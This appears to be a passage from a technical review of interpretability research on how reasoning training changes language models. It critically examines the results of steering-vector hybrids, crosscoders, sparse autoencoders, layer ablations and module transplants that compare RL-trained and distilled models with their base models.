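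The SAE was trained on activations averaged over complete sentences, but during generation it classifies a single position, often before the sentence has been written. The category it assigns therefore depends on the information in the trained model's activations about the coming text.

### Results for RL-trained and distilled models

Venhoff and colleagues tested the hybrids on GSM8K, MATH-500 and a separate set of MATH problems. The table shows the average recovery over the three tests.

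| Reasoning-trained model | Further training | Average recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| ORZ (0.5B, 1.5B, 7B, 32B) | RL | about 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill (Qwen 1.5B, Llama 8B) | Distillation | about 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill (Qwen 14B, 32B) | Distillation | about 15–20% |
| QwQ-32B | Supervised fine-tuning, then RL | about 20% |

For the RL-trained pairs, the program steered only about 5% to 12% of the tokens.

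The researchers report 11% for distillation, but the four distilled pairs average about 8.5%. Including QwQ-32B gives (4 × 8.5 + 20) / 5 ≈ 11%. In an earlier abstract, Venhoff and colleagues counted five RL-trained models and four distilled ones, so they had grouped QwQ-32B with the RL-trained models. With the final results, that grouping would lower the RL average from 76% to about 65%, a larger change than in the distillation average. The contrast between RL and distillation is large either way.

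The average also doesn't show how recovery differed between tests. The high recovery rates on GSM8K depend heavily on the low base scores. On MATH-500, where the baseline seems less distorted, recovery was 95% for the 0.5B pair and only 60% for the 32B pair. Four models are too few to establish a trend with size, but the 76% average is a poor guide to how well steering would work on larger models and harder problems.

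The three 32B models share a base model, so only they allow a direct comparison of training methods. Steering recovered much more of the gap to ORZ-32B than to the other two. The 1.5B comparison shows the same pattern, but its two trained models started from different base models. The other pairs have no counterpart of the same size trained by the other method. The contrast between RL and distillation therefore depends heavily on three models that also differ in training data and training length.

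### From a general claim to a contrast between training methods

In the October 2025 version of the study, Venhoff and colleagues reported a recovery rate of up to 91% and drew a broader conclusion. They argued that reasoning training in general mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, and suggested that this is why distillation works so well on small models. In the 2026 version, they concluded the opposite about distillation.

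None of the trained models in the October version had learned by RL alone. Four were distilled, and the fifth was QwQ-32B, which the researchers treated as an RL-trained model. The 2026 version added the four ORZ models and changed the steering method:

| | October 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Text used to train the vectors | Whole sentences that the base model found unlikely | The trained model's next token at disagreement positions |
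| Steering strength | The trained model chooses among several steered tokens | A small network sets the strength |
| Prompt for base model and hybrid | An instruction to explain the reasoning step by step | The question and "A:" |
| Recovery, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 82% on GSM8K, 57% on MATH-500 | About 15–20% on average |
| Recovery, QwQ-32B | 91% on MATH-500 | About 20% on average |

The October method gave the trained model much more influence over the text. For Qwen2.5-32B, the program tried six steering strengths. For the smaller base models, it tried all 50 combinations of ten strengths and five ranges of earlier tokens to steer. It then kept the steered token to which the trained model assigned the highest probability. This resembles token swapping, except that the base model has to produce the candidates.

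The hybrids did better with more combinations of settings to choose from. With the full set, the Qwen2.5-14B hybrid scored 75.4% on MATH-500 and recovered 60.4% of the gap between the base and trained models. With a smaller set, it scored 69.4% and recovered 38.8%. The same reduction lowered the Llama-3.1-8B hybrid's score from 29.6% to 22.4%, below the base model's 27.8%. The larger search may have found better steering strengths, but it also gave the trained model more tokens to choose from.

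The October baselines also varied. Venhoff and colleagues listed Qwen2.5-32B at 59.4% on MATH-500 when they paired it with the distilled model and at 63.4% when they paired it with QwQ-32B, although the prompt was the same. Using 63.4% for both would lower the distilled pair's recovery from 57% to about 50%.

The revised method is a better test of the idea, because the trained model no longer selects the individual tokens. But recovery fell for the same model pairs, so the recovery rate depends strongly on how researchers build the hybrid. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the original method suggested that the base model already had most of the necessary mechanisms, while the revised method suggested that it lacked most of them.

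### Removing parts of the hybrid

A hybrid could improve for reasons unrelated to reasoning categories. For example, any push away from the base model's usual style might help. In the October version, Venhoff and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B on MATH-500. In addition to the category vectors, this hybrid used a bias vector, a general vector trained on sentences from all categories. They compared the full hybrid with three altered versions:

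| System | Accuracy | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.4% | 0% |
| Bias vector only | 76.8% | 58% |
| Bias vector and random vectors | 77.2% | 60% |
| Bias vector and randomly chosen categories | 77.8% | 63% |
| Full hybrid | 84.4% | 91% |

The bias vector alone accounts for 13.4 of the hybrid's 21 points of improvement, or almost two thirds. Adding random vectors, or real category vectors applied at random, gave almost no further improvement. Differences of a point or less could easily be noise on a test of 500 problems. The right category vectors at the right positions added about 7 points more, so their content and timing both mattered.

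Venhoff and colleagues had a language model compare 500 pairs of responses to find out what the bias vector does. Each pair had one response from the base model and one from the base model with only this vector added. The base model tended to write brief numbered steps and go straight to formulas. With the bias vector, it restated the problem, explained its approach, recalled relevant theorems and checked intermediate results. The researchers call these changes stylistic and structural, but recalling a theorem or checking a result can change the answer, so it isn't clear here how to separate style from reasoning.

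In other base models, an opening such as "Okay" had a similar effect. Supplying a good opening and then adding the category vectors would show whether the bias vector does more than the opening does.

In the four ablations of the 2026 hybrid, random substitutes again reduced or removed the gains. These ablations don't test whether the base model could find the right positions itself, because the trained model still guides the hybrid unless the researchers replace its choices with random ones.

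Much of the steering happened while the model was working with numbers and formulas rather than deciding whether to check or change course, which also bears on the claim that RL teaches timing. In the October tests with QwQ-32B on MATH-500, "Stating Known Equations" accounted for 24.3% of the steered tokens, "Presenting Conclusions" for 21.3%, "Numeric computations" for 20.7% and "Planning Next Steps" for 20.5%. For the distilled 32B model, "Evaluating Expressions" accounted for 43.0%.

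The mix of categories also differed greatly between models. With the distilled 14B model, "Problem Restatement" and "Metacognitive Markers" (phrases such as "let me try to think it through") made up 96% of the steered tokens on MATH-500. That model's SAE had only five features and used activations from a late layer, so the difference may come from how the researchers divided the sentences. Similar category names don't show that two models share a mechanism.

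### A failed replication of the October version

In *Reproducibility Report for 'Base Models Know How to Reason'*, Nasvytis (2025) tried to reproduce the October results for the smallest pair, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and its distilled counterpart. He trained all 16 vectors (15 for the categories and one bias vector) and tested the hybrid on 500 GSM8K problems. He graded every response twice, once with the original program for extracting numerical answers and once with an extended version that recognised more formats.

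| System | October paper | Replication, original grading | Replication, extended grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 83.8% | 66.4% | 78.4% |
| Hybrid | 80.8% | 51.8% | 59.4% |
| Distilled model | 80.8% | 63.4% | 70.2% |

In the replication, steering lowered the base model's accuracy by 14.6 or 19.0 points, compared with 3.0 points in the original study. Nasvytis attributes much of the discrepancy to grading. By default, the original code used GPT-4.1 to judge the answers, which was too expensive for the replication. When he read the first ten hybrid responses, he found that the original program had marked some correct answers wrong because of their format.

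Formatting doesn't fully explain the hybrid's low score. The extended grading raised the base model's accuracy by 12.0 points and the hybrid's by only 7.6, so the difference between them grew. The steering settings may be another factor. In the original study, the same hybrid scored only 75.4% with a smaller set of strengths and token ranges, and Nasvytis notes that limited computing power may have restricted the settings he explored. He also doesn't rule out an error in his code.

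This pair was also unsuitable for testing whether steering can transfer reasoning. The distilled model did worse than its base model on GSM8K in both the original study and the replication, so there was no gain to recover. The result shows that the October method could do considerable harm and that its scores were sensitive to evaluation details. It provides no evidence about the RL-trained pairs or the revised method, for which no independent replication appears to exist.

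### Did the base model already know how?

Because recovery was high for the RL-trained pairs, Venhoff and colleagues infer that the base models already had the necessary reasoning mechanisms. Part of this inference is well supported. For these pairs, the program leaves about 88% to 95% of tokens unsteered. At those positions, the base model already prefers the same token as the trained model, so it can carry out most of a solution when the preceding text has set up the right approach. Token-swapping experiments led to the same conclusion.

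The rest of the inference is less certain because the heuristic depends on the trained model. The researchers describe the heuristic as a classifier extracted from that model, but the model must still process the whole text so that the program can find the disagreement positions and the SAE can read the model's activations. The heuristic may therefore use anything the trained model has computed, including the result of the next calculation.

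Suppose the base model is about to write that 7 × 9 is 56, but assigns 63 nearly as high a probability. The trained model's top answer is 63, so the program detects a disagreement and adds the vector for numerical computation. If the vector slightly lowers the probability of 56, the base model may write 63 instead. The hybrid's correct answer would then appear to come from a calculation mechanism in the base model, although the trained model's output had revealed the mistake.

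An experimenter could test for this by using no steering vector and taking the base model's second-choice token wherever the two models disagree. The trained model would then be used only to reject the base model's first choice. If accuracy rose almost as much as with steering, the category vectors would explain little of the gain. The experimenter could also record how often the steered model writes the trained model's preferred token, to see how closely steering resembles token swapping.

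Venhoff and colleagues argue that a hybrid with only 5 to 15 vectors can't succeed by memorising outputs. In the October version, they also argued that the vectors hold too little information to push the base model towards the right tokens across hundreds of problems. Each vector has to work for many problems, so it can't contain the answer to any one of them. But the number of vectors doesn't measure how much the trained model can communicate during a response, because the program chooses among them repeatedly.

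In the October test with QwQ-32B on MATH-500, the program steered about 98 tokens per response, choosing among ten categories each time. Each choice can carry log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 bits of information, so together they could carry up to 98 × 3.3 ≈ 325 bits, far more than the roughly 10 bits needed to specify a whole number below 1,000. The positions of the steered tokens could carry more. These are upper limits, and the researchers did not train the vectors to transmit encoded numbers. The trained model's knowledge would more realistically reach the hybrid through small hints about which tokens are wrong.

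Another difficulty is that the vectors are also trained. The base model's weights stay fixed, but the vectors are optimised to make it predict the trained model's tokens, which is a small form of fine-tuning. Good performance with the vectors added doesn't by itself show that the base model already had a matching mechanism.

The small size of the vectors limits what they can add. For Qwen2.5-7B, 15 vectors of 3,584 numbers each contain 53,760 numbers in total, while the model has about 7 billion weights. That seems too few to hold all the algebra in a correct solution, so the vectors more plausibly activate or redirect computations that the base model can already perform. High accuracy can't establish that each vector activates a single mechanism, such as checking.

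A related direction in the base model's activations also does not guarantee that the base model has the behaviour. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues derived a vector for backtracking from base-model activations. The vector made the reasoning-trained model backtrack but not the base model.

A more direct test of the base model would remove the trained model from generation. Researchers could train a small classifier on the base model's activations to choose the positions and categories, then run the base model with only this classifier and the steering vectors. High recovery would mean a simple rule based on the base model's activations is enough to make these choices, while low recovery would suggest that choosing when to steer requires information only the trained model has.

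### What low recovery says about distillation

Venhoff and colleagues explain the contrast with distilled models by elimination. The distilled and RL-trained models reach similar accuracy, and their categories are of similar quality, so they conclude that the difference in recovery must come from the vectors. They argue that the vectors fail for distilled models because distillation has taught those models mechanisms that the base model lacks. In a summary for general readers, they write that this training had taught the models "genuinely new skills".

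This leaves out other reasons the vectors might fail. Distillation changes a model's predictions at many more positions than RL does, and it would be hard to reproduce those changes with a few vectors, even if many of the changes only reflected the stronger model's writing style. Steering can also hurt performance if it moves the base model towards an unfamiliar style without enabling it to continue in that style.

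The 2,048-token limit may also have affected the comparison. If a trained model's responses are longer than this, the vectors are trained only on the beginnings, which include few of the later corrections or conclusions. The effect would be larger for models that write longer responses.

Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that low recovery may be due to weak vectors, and that they tested the method only on mathematics. When they introduce the method, they describe low recovery as a sign that the trained model learned something their construction "cannot represent". This reading is more cautious than their claim about new skills and fits the evidence better. The October method's higher recovery rates for the same distilled models also suggest that the construction causes at least some of the shortfall, although that method relied more on the trained model.

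Supervised fine-tuning might have given QwQ-32B mechanisms that the base model lacked, or it might have changed the model's style so much that a few vectors could no longer reproduce the difference. The results are consistent with both explanations. Researchers could separate the effects of the training stages by steering each checkpoint towards the next. With Olmo 3 Think, for example, they could steer the base model towards the fine-tuned checkpoint, and the last checkpoint before RL towards the final model. If RL mainly teaches timing, recovery should be high for the RL stage even in a model that was fine-tuned first.

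## Which internal features change with reasoning training?

Researchers have also studied how reasoning training changes a model's features, which are directions in the residual stream that become active on some kind of text, such as the start of a new step or a multiplication sign. They have mostly found changes in when and how strongly the model uses features it had before training. But their methods are poor at detecting new features, so this evidence is weaker than it may seem.

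### Matching features between models

Features have no shared labels across models, so if researchers train a separate SAE on each model, feature 500 in one SAE is unrelated to feature 500 in the other.

Researchers can test whether the two models share a direction by computing a steering vector from one model's activations and adding it to the other's. If the vector has the same effect in both, the models share the direction and the mechanisms in later layers that respond to it.

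Researchers can also train a single SAE on activations pooled from several training checkpoints, then compare how active each of its fixed directions is at each checkpoint. A feature that appears only late in training can receive a direction because the pool includes the late checkpoints.

A crosscoder is a dictionary of features trained on both models at once. It reads both models' activations on the same text and computes one strength f_j for each feature j. Each feature has a separate direction d_j in each model, and the crosscoder uses these to reconstruct both sets of activations:

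base activations ≈ Σ f_j × d_j(base) + b(base)

trained activations ≈ Σ f_j × d_j(trained) + b(trained)

If a feature's direction has almost zero length in the base model but not in the trained one, training appears to have created the feature.

### Features that only appear to be new

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that many of these apparent discoveries are false. The original crosscoder keeps few features active at once by adding a penalty for each one, equal to its activation f_j times the combined length of its two directions, one for each model. If a feature is present in both models but weaker in the base model, this penalty can shrink the base direction to zero, so the feature wrongly appears to be absent from the base model.

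The penalty is also the same whether the crosscoder stores a shared feature once or as two separate features. Suppose a feature has strength 2 and a direction of length 1 in each model. Storing it once adds 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 to the penalty. Storing it as two features, one for each model, adds 2 × (1 + 0) + 2 × (0 + 1) = 4. If the crosscoder learns the two separate features, the one for the reasoning-trained model looks new even though the base model also has it.

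To detect such errors, Minder and colleagues calculated how well each feature's direction in the trained model fitted the activations of both models. They also trained crosscoders with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features instead of penalising their size. Under this limit, replacing a shared feature with two separate ones takes up two places instead of one.

| Models compared | Crosscoder | Apparently new features | False |
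|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, before and after chat training | Original | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) |
| Gemma 2 2B, before and after chat training | BatchTopK | 134 | 1 (1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, before and after further RL | Original | 59 | 58 (98%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, before and after further RL | BatchTopK | 0 | 0 |

In the reasoning pair, 59 features would have appeared to be new after RL under the original crosscoder, but the model had nearly all of them before RL. The starting model had already been distilled, so the comparison doesn't cover anything that distillation added.

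BatchTopK can miss new features because it favors features shared by both models. For example, a feature that reduces the reconstruction error by 0.6 in each model has a total benefit of 1.2, so it displaces one that reduces the error by 1.0 in the trained model alone. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) argues that existing crosscoders are not sensitive enough to recover subtle changes from fine-tuning.

Crosscoders also can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in new contexts. In the original Gemma crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of nearly identical directions, each with one direction assigned to each model. In about 60% of the pairs, the two directions were active mainly in different contexts. Training can therefore change when a model uses a feature without changing the feature's direction.

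### A backtracking direction that works in only one model

Ward and colleagues studied backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning or tries another approach, often after writing "Wait". They compared Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B:

1. The distilled model wrote solutions to 300 prompts, and GPT-4o labelled the sentences that backtracked.
2. Both models read these solutions. The researchers recorded activations at layer 10 of 32, about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtracking sentence. This window usually covered the beginning of the previous sentence.
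3. For each model, they subtracted the average activation over all sentences from the average before backtracking sentences. This gave one steering vector per model.
4. They added each vector to both models during generation and measured how often the words "wait" and "hmm" appeared.

The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, whereas two random directions in such a large space would have a similarity close to 0. Both vectors made the distilled model backtrack more often, to a similar extent, but neither made the base model backtrack.

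Other changes to the distilled model's activations had much weaker effects. These included random noise, amplified activations, the average activation, and vectors for deduction and for setting up a problem. Noise did make the model write "Wait" somewhat more often. At layer 10, the base-derived vector did not simply raise the probability of words like "wait" in the output. Vectors from later layers were more directly tied to these words but worked less well for steering.

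It isn't clear what the direction represents. It is active on many tokens in ordinary reasoning text and does not reliably predict when the model will backtrack. In a post about the work, the researchers say they investigated whether it represents uncertainty, but the results were inconclusive. They suspect it is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking.

Counting words is also an imperfect measure of backtracking. The researchers read the sentences the count identified and found that about 83% did backtrack. Agreement between the count and GPT-4o's labels fell as steering became stronger, so some of the increase may come from the model writing "Wait" without reconsidering anything.

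Ward and colleagues emphasise reuse: the base model already represents something that tends to precede backtracking, and training teaches the model to use it. The result can also be read as showing that training creates a new circuit, made up of later-layer components that turn this signal into backtracking. Both readings can be true, because the base model could have the signal without the circuit that uses it. They differ in what they imply about ability, since a new circuit would mean that the base model had an ingredient of backtracking but could not yet backtrack.

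The experiment does not prove that the circuit is new. The base model may have a weaker version that only works in text where "Wait" would be a natural continuation, and the researchers do not specify what text the base model was continuing. Still, the result fits other findings on Llama-3.1-8B. Category vectors recovered about 0% of the gap for this pair, and the search for an effective opening also failed on this base model. Repeating the experiment with an RL-trained model would show whether the result is specific to distillation.

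### What a short RL run changes

Du and colleagues used one SAE to track features during RL. Their main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, was already instruction-tuned, so they did not start from a base model. They trained it on mathematics with GRPO for 600 steps and saved 13 checkpoints, including the model before RL. The SAE read the residual stream at layer 27 of 28 and had 12,288 features, with 32 active at a time.

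Each feature's drift is its average activation after training minus its average before. Only about ten features changed substantially. The ones that strengthened were active on arithmetic operators, the edges of LaTeX formulas, paragraph breaks and the beginnings of reasoning steps. The ones that weakened were active on connecting text and on the objects and units in the problem. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps.

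The main features drifted in the same direction on different training data and with the REINFORCE algorithm. Across all features, however, the rank correlation between the drifts under different algorithms averaged only 0.42. The SAE also left about 52% of the variation in the activations unexplained, so it could have missed important changes.

To find out how much of the improvement came from formatting, the researchers compared strict accuracy, which required the answer to be in a prescribed wrapper, with lenient accuracy. They also steered the starting model by adding the directions of the strengthened features.

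| System | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Responses with the wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Starting model, steered | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After RL | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

RL raised strict accuracy by 12.5 points but lenient accuracy by only 3.3, so about three quarters of the gain came from formatting. The confidence intervals imply that the test had about 120 problems, so the lenient gain is about four problems and could easily be noise.

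According to the abstract, steering recovers around 80% of RL's gain, but the strict scores in the table give 114%. Both figures mainly measure how well steering transfers the answer format, because RL barely raised the lenient scores. Random directions did not produce the same improvement, so these features do affect formatting.

A separate evaluation compared RL training with adding solved examples to the prompt. On GSM8K, the examples raised the starting model's accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost the 76.0% it reached after RL. On MATH-500, they raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, compared with 61.4% after RL. RL may therefore have added more beyond the effect of the examples on the harder test. But the same examples lowered the RL-trained model's MATH-500 score to 45.0%, so the prompt may have limited both models.

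### Longer training and arithmetic features

The short run levelled off because its learning rate had fallen, not because the model had reached a limit. Du and colleagues therefore continued training for 2,000 steps at a constant rate. Lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, and 98.3% of responses used the wrapper.

The text describes the 10.8-point gain as an improvement over the end of the short run, but the table lists the starting score of 30.0% as the untrained model's. The wrapper rate given with that score, 10.8%, also fits the untrained model much better than the model after the short run. The gain therefore probably includes both stages of RL. If the test again had about 120 problems, it amounts to 13 more correct answers. The researchers call this a modest reasoning gain but give no confidence interval.

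They also tested whether the starting model could already solve the problems that RL fixed, using a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. With greedy decoding, they found 29 GSM8K problems that it answered wrongly before RL and correctly afterwards. The base model solved all 29 at least once in 64 samples, and 23.5% of its individual attempts were correct. This supports the elicitation account for grade-school problems, but does not show whether RL adds abilities on harder ones.

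In another experiment, the researchers removed from the RL-trained model a small set of features that are active during arithmetic. Its lenient accuracy fell from 35.8% to 24.2% on GSM8K and from 20.8% to 11.7% on MATH-500. Removing a set of formatting features changed accuracy by less than a point, and removing the arithmetic features had little effect on general knowledge or logic questions. Elsewhere the study reports drops of 30 to 37 points on GSM8K but doesn't explain why they are larger.

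These ablations show that the trained model needs the features for arithmetic. The researchers do not report removing the same features from the starting model, so the results do not establish that RL added anything to them.

Holding the features at a fixed level in the starting model raised accuracy by only about 6 points, or about 18% of the roughly 34 points gained from RL. The RL-trained model kept the features active throughout its response, while their activity faded in the starting model. Du and colleagues conclude that reasoning depends on a computation that the model has to sustain, which a constant vector can't replace. Category vectors, whose timing depended on the trained model, recovered much more of the gap for RL-trained models.

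### Patterns over a whole response

Average feature activity does not show how a model moves from one kind of step to another. Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, studied this by dividing responses into a sequence of hidden states. They took the activation at the end of each sentence, compressed it into a shorter vector z, and fitted a statistical model:

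z(next sentence) = A_s × z(current sentence) + b_s + noise

Each state s has its own matrix A_s and offset b_s, so activations change differently in each state. The statistical model also estimates the probability of moving from each state to every other.

The table shows averages over four benchmarks. The first three reasoning-trained models are DeepSeek-R1 distilled models, and the fourth is QwQ-32B.

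| Base model | States in use, base → trained | Chance of staying in a state | Distance from random switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.60 |

Despite the study's title, only the Llama pair shows a clear rise in persistence. Harrasse and colleagues put more weight on the distance in the last column, which increases for every pair. But those values follow almost entirely from the other two columns, so they are not separate evidence of reorganisation. If staying in the same state is the only move more likely than under random switching, the distance equals the chance of staying minus the reciprocal of the number of states. For the trained 1.5B model, that gives 0.79 −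 1/5.30 ≈ 0.60, compared with the reported 0.61. The same calculation comes within 0.02 of all eight values.

The researchers fitted the states to the models' own responses, so the remaining differences may partly come from the text. A response with more varied kinds of sentences would probably need more states. The differences remained on problems that both models solved, so accuracy does not explain them. Having both models read the same responses would be a better test of whether their internal processing differs.

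When the researchers shuffled the state labels, the statistical model predicted the next activation less accurately. This shows that the labels contain information about the activations, but it doesn't show that the language model needs these states to reason. The researchers also report that transplanting the trained models' dynamics into base models improved performance on difficult problems, which would be more direct evidence.

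They suggest that RL makes states persistent by rewarding consistent strategies. Their main comparison can't test this, because none of the four reasoning models was trained with RL alone.

### Reorganised features in Tic-Tac-Toe

In a simple game, researchers can list every position and calculate the best move, so they know which concepts a good player might use. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, used GRPO to teach Tic-Tac-Toe to three instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. They ran activations through an SAE, projected the result onto two dimensions, and measured how well different kinds of board separated along the main axis. The table shows this separation at layer 12 of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. A larger number means the property that distinguishes the boards is more prominent.

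| Property of the board | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 5,285 | 316 |
| Stage of the game | 274 | 2,330 |
| Strategic situation, such as having to block | 82 | 194 |
| Symmetry class | 26 | 12 |

With reasoning training, the stage of the game became much more prominent in the model's internal features, while the strategic situation remained weakly represented. Training had rearranged information that was already there. Classifiers trained on the raw activations could identify whose turn it was and the stage of the game perfectly both before and after reasoning training, and their scores for strategy and symmetry hardly changed.

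Accuracy nevertheless rose a great deal. The trained models chose the best move in 27% to 76% of positions, depending on the model and setting. The original models did so in only 0.4% to 8.0%, even when a program forced them to use the required answer format.

The rearranged features are the most visible change during training, but they do not seem to explain this gain and may have little to do with which move the model chooses. Steering along the turn direction in the middle layers did not change the chosen move. But when the researchers copied activations from one board to another at layer 25 of 28, the model switched to the other board's best move in 66 of 100 cases, compared with 12 when they copied from an unrelated board.

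Nagar and Tan conclude that the models learned to use information in the prompt better and did not develop strategic concepts. But they measured activations at the last token of the prompt, before the models wrote any reasoning, so they would have missed concepts that the models work out in their responses. They also tested only seven properties, and the models could represent other useful ones.

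### Agreement and conflict

None of these studies found a clearly new feature that explains the gain from training. The backtracking direction exists in the base model, the more reliable crosscoder showed no features unique to the RL-trained model, and the information about Tic-Tac-Toe boards was available before RL.

Better formatting accounted for most of the gain in the short mathematics run but not in Tic-Tac-Toe. The mathematics model could already reach many correct answers but rarely put them in the required format, whereas the Tic-Tac-Toe models played badly even when they used the right format. The share of a gain that comes from formatting therefore depends on the task and on what the starting model can already do.

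The findings also differ on how widespread the changes are. Du and colleagues found that a short RL run substantially changed about ten features, while Harrasse and colleagues describe a global reorganisation. Differences in training method may explain some of this, since distillation also changes next-token predictions at many more positions than RL does. But the two studies measured such different things that their results can't settle the question.

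The backtracking and arithmetic experiments both show that activating a feature in the starting model does not always produce the trained model's behaviour. Training may have changed the weights that respond to a feature while leaving the feature almost the same. Comparing features alone would miss this change, so researchers also need to examine the layers and components that use those features.

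## Which layers and modules carry the difference?

A layer may be essential for mathematics without having changed in training, and training may raise accuracy by changing a layer that does little of the calculation. For example, Wang and colleagues reproduced the benefit of a good opening word by editing a single matrix in the last layer.

Ablating one layer at a time shows which layers a model needs. Researchers find out which changes from reasoning training matter by moving a whole layer, a module (one component of a layer, such as its MLP) or activations between the base and reasoning-trained models.

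### Disabling one layer at a time

If researchers set all the weights in a layer's attention and MLP components to zero, the residual stream passes through that layer almost unchanged.

In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) disabled one layer at a time in four versions each of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B: base, instruction-tuned, distilled and RL-trained. They tested each altered model on GSM8K, MATH-500 and TriviaQA, a set of factual questions.

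Mathematical accuracy fell most when layer 23 of 28 was removed in all four Qwen versions, and layers 15 and 18 of 32 in the Llama versions. Removing these layers lowered accuracy by 60% to 80%. Removing one of the first layers also caused severe losses, but it left the models unable to write coherent text. On TriviaQA, no layer stood out, and the largest losses were only 10% to 30%.

Nepal and colleagues conclude that mathematical reasoning is concentrated in a few layers, which become important during pretraining and remain so after later training. Two of their sample responses suggest that these layers have a narrower role, in arithmetic, though two examples are weak evidence. One problem was to work out how long it takes to read 120 pages at 8 pages per 20 minutes. Without layer 23, the Qwen base model correctly set up the division 120/0.4 but gave 2,400 minutes instead of 300. Without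 layer 15, the Llama base model also planned the solution correctly but calculated 20/8 as 4 instead of 2.5.

The contrast with factual recall may also reflect the length of the answers. If removing a layer makes each step go wrong 5% of the time, a one-step answer is still right 95% of the time, but a 20-step solution is right only 36% of the time. A layer could therefore seem critical for mathematics because long solutions have more steps that can go wrong.

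Which layers appear to matter also depends on how answers are scored. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested the models on MMLU's multiple-choice questions. When scoring only compared the probabilities of the answer options, accuracy fell mainly when the earliest layers were removed. When the models had to write out an answer, removing middle and later layers also caused large drops.

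### Why the same critical layers can hide a change

Suppose a base model solves 50% of a set of problems and its trained version solves 80%. Without layer 23, both solve 10%. The layer is critical in both models, but training may have improved layer 23, or it may have left layer 23 alone and improved the layers around it. Ablation can't show which explains the gain, because it removes both what the layer did before training and anything training added.

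Replacing the trained model's layer 23 with the base model's would distinguish between these explanations. If accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, the gain would depend on changes in that layer. If accuracy stayed at 80%, the gain wouldn't require those changes.

Nepal and colleagues found that further training did not make a different layer critical. But they did not exchange layers between models, so their results do not show where training made its improvements. One of their comparisons is also less direct than it looks, because the distilled Qwen model was made from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, not the general Qwen2.5-7B.

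Song and colleagues argue instead that distillation changes the pattern by spreading reasoning more evenly over the layers, because the distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B was slightly more robust than the base model when they removed deeper layers. However, they describe the base model's GSM8K accuracy as most sensitive to middle and deep layers when the prompt includes eight solved examples, but to early and middle layers with a step-by-step prompt. If the prompt can shift the pattern this much, a small difference between two models is weak evidence that distillation reorganised the reasoning.

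### The output-projection hypothesis

Shao and Wu (2025), in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, looked for the gain in one type of module across all layers. Attention consists of several heads, which gather information from earlier positions separately. A matrix called the output projection, W_o, then combines their results and writes them to the residual stream:

Attention output = W_o × (results of all heads, joined into one vector)

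Shao and Wu propose that this matrix is the most important module for reasoning, and perhaps the only one responsible for it. They noticed that distillation had changed it more than most other modules. To test their proposal, they copied one type of module at a time from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B into its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, replacing it in every layer without further training.

| Modules taken from the distilled model | AIME 2024 | Average response in tokens |
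|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 6.7% | 2,421 |
| Output projections | 20.0% | 5,418 |
| Query, key and value projections | 0.0% | 2,058 |
| MLPs | 0.0% | 15,532 |
| All (distilled model) | 23.3% | 11,892 |

The query, key and value projections are the matrices that determine where each head looks and what it collects.

The 80% recovery rate for the output projections comes from only 30 problems, of which the base model solved two, the hybrid six and the distilled model seven. If the results for the base model and the hybrid were independent, a difference of four or more problems would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

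The other modules may still contribute to the gain, even though swapping them failed. The hybrid with the distilled model's MLPs repeated phrases about walking speeds until the text became meaningless. Training adjusts all the modules together, so a transplanted MLP may fail because it doesn't match the rest of the hybrid. The output projections may simply be the easiest modules to transplant.

The swap also failed in larger 7B models, where it made responses longer but did not notably improve performance on hard problems. Shao and Wu suspected a mismatch in the layers' normalisation weights, which rescale the residual stream, but copying those weights too did not help.

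They therefore trained only selected modules of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, on 1,000 written solutions. In every version, they also trained the normalisation weights, the input matrix that converts tokens to vectors, and the output matrix that converts vectors to token scores.

| Modules trained | Weights trained | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.7% | 83.6% | 48.5% |
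| Input and output matrices | 1.5B | 20.0% | 75.6% | 44.4% |
| The same, plus output projections | 3.2B | 36.7% | 89.0% | 52.0% |
| The same, plus query, key and value projections | 5.6B | 30.0% | 88.6% | 52.5% |
| All modules | 32.8B | 36.7% | 90.6% | 59.1% |

Adding the output projections recovered the whole gain of full training on AIME, 77% of it on MATH-500 and 33% on GPQA-Diamond. A model can therefore learn much of the new behaviour by changing these matrices. Shao and Wu did not train a comparable number of MLP weights instead, so those might work as well. The result also doesn't establish that ordinary training produces the gain by changing these matrices.

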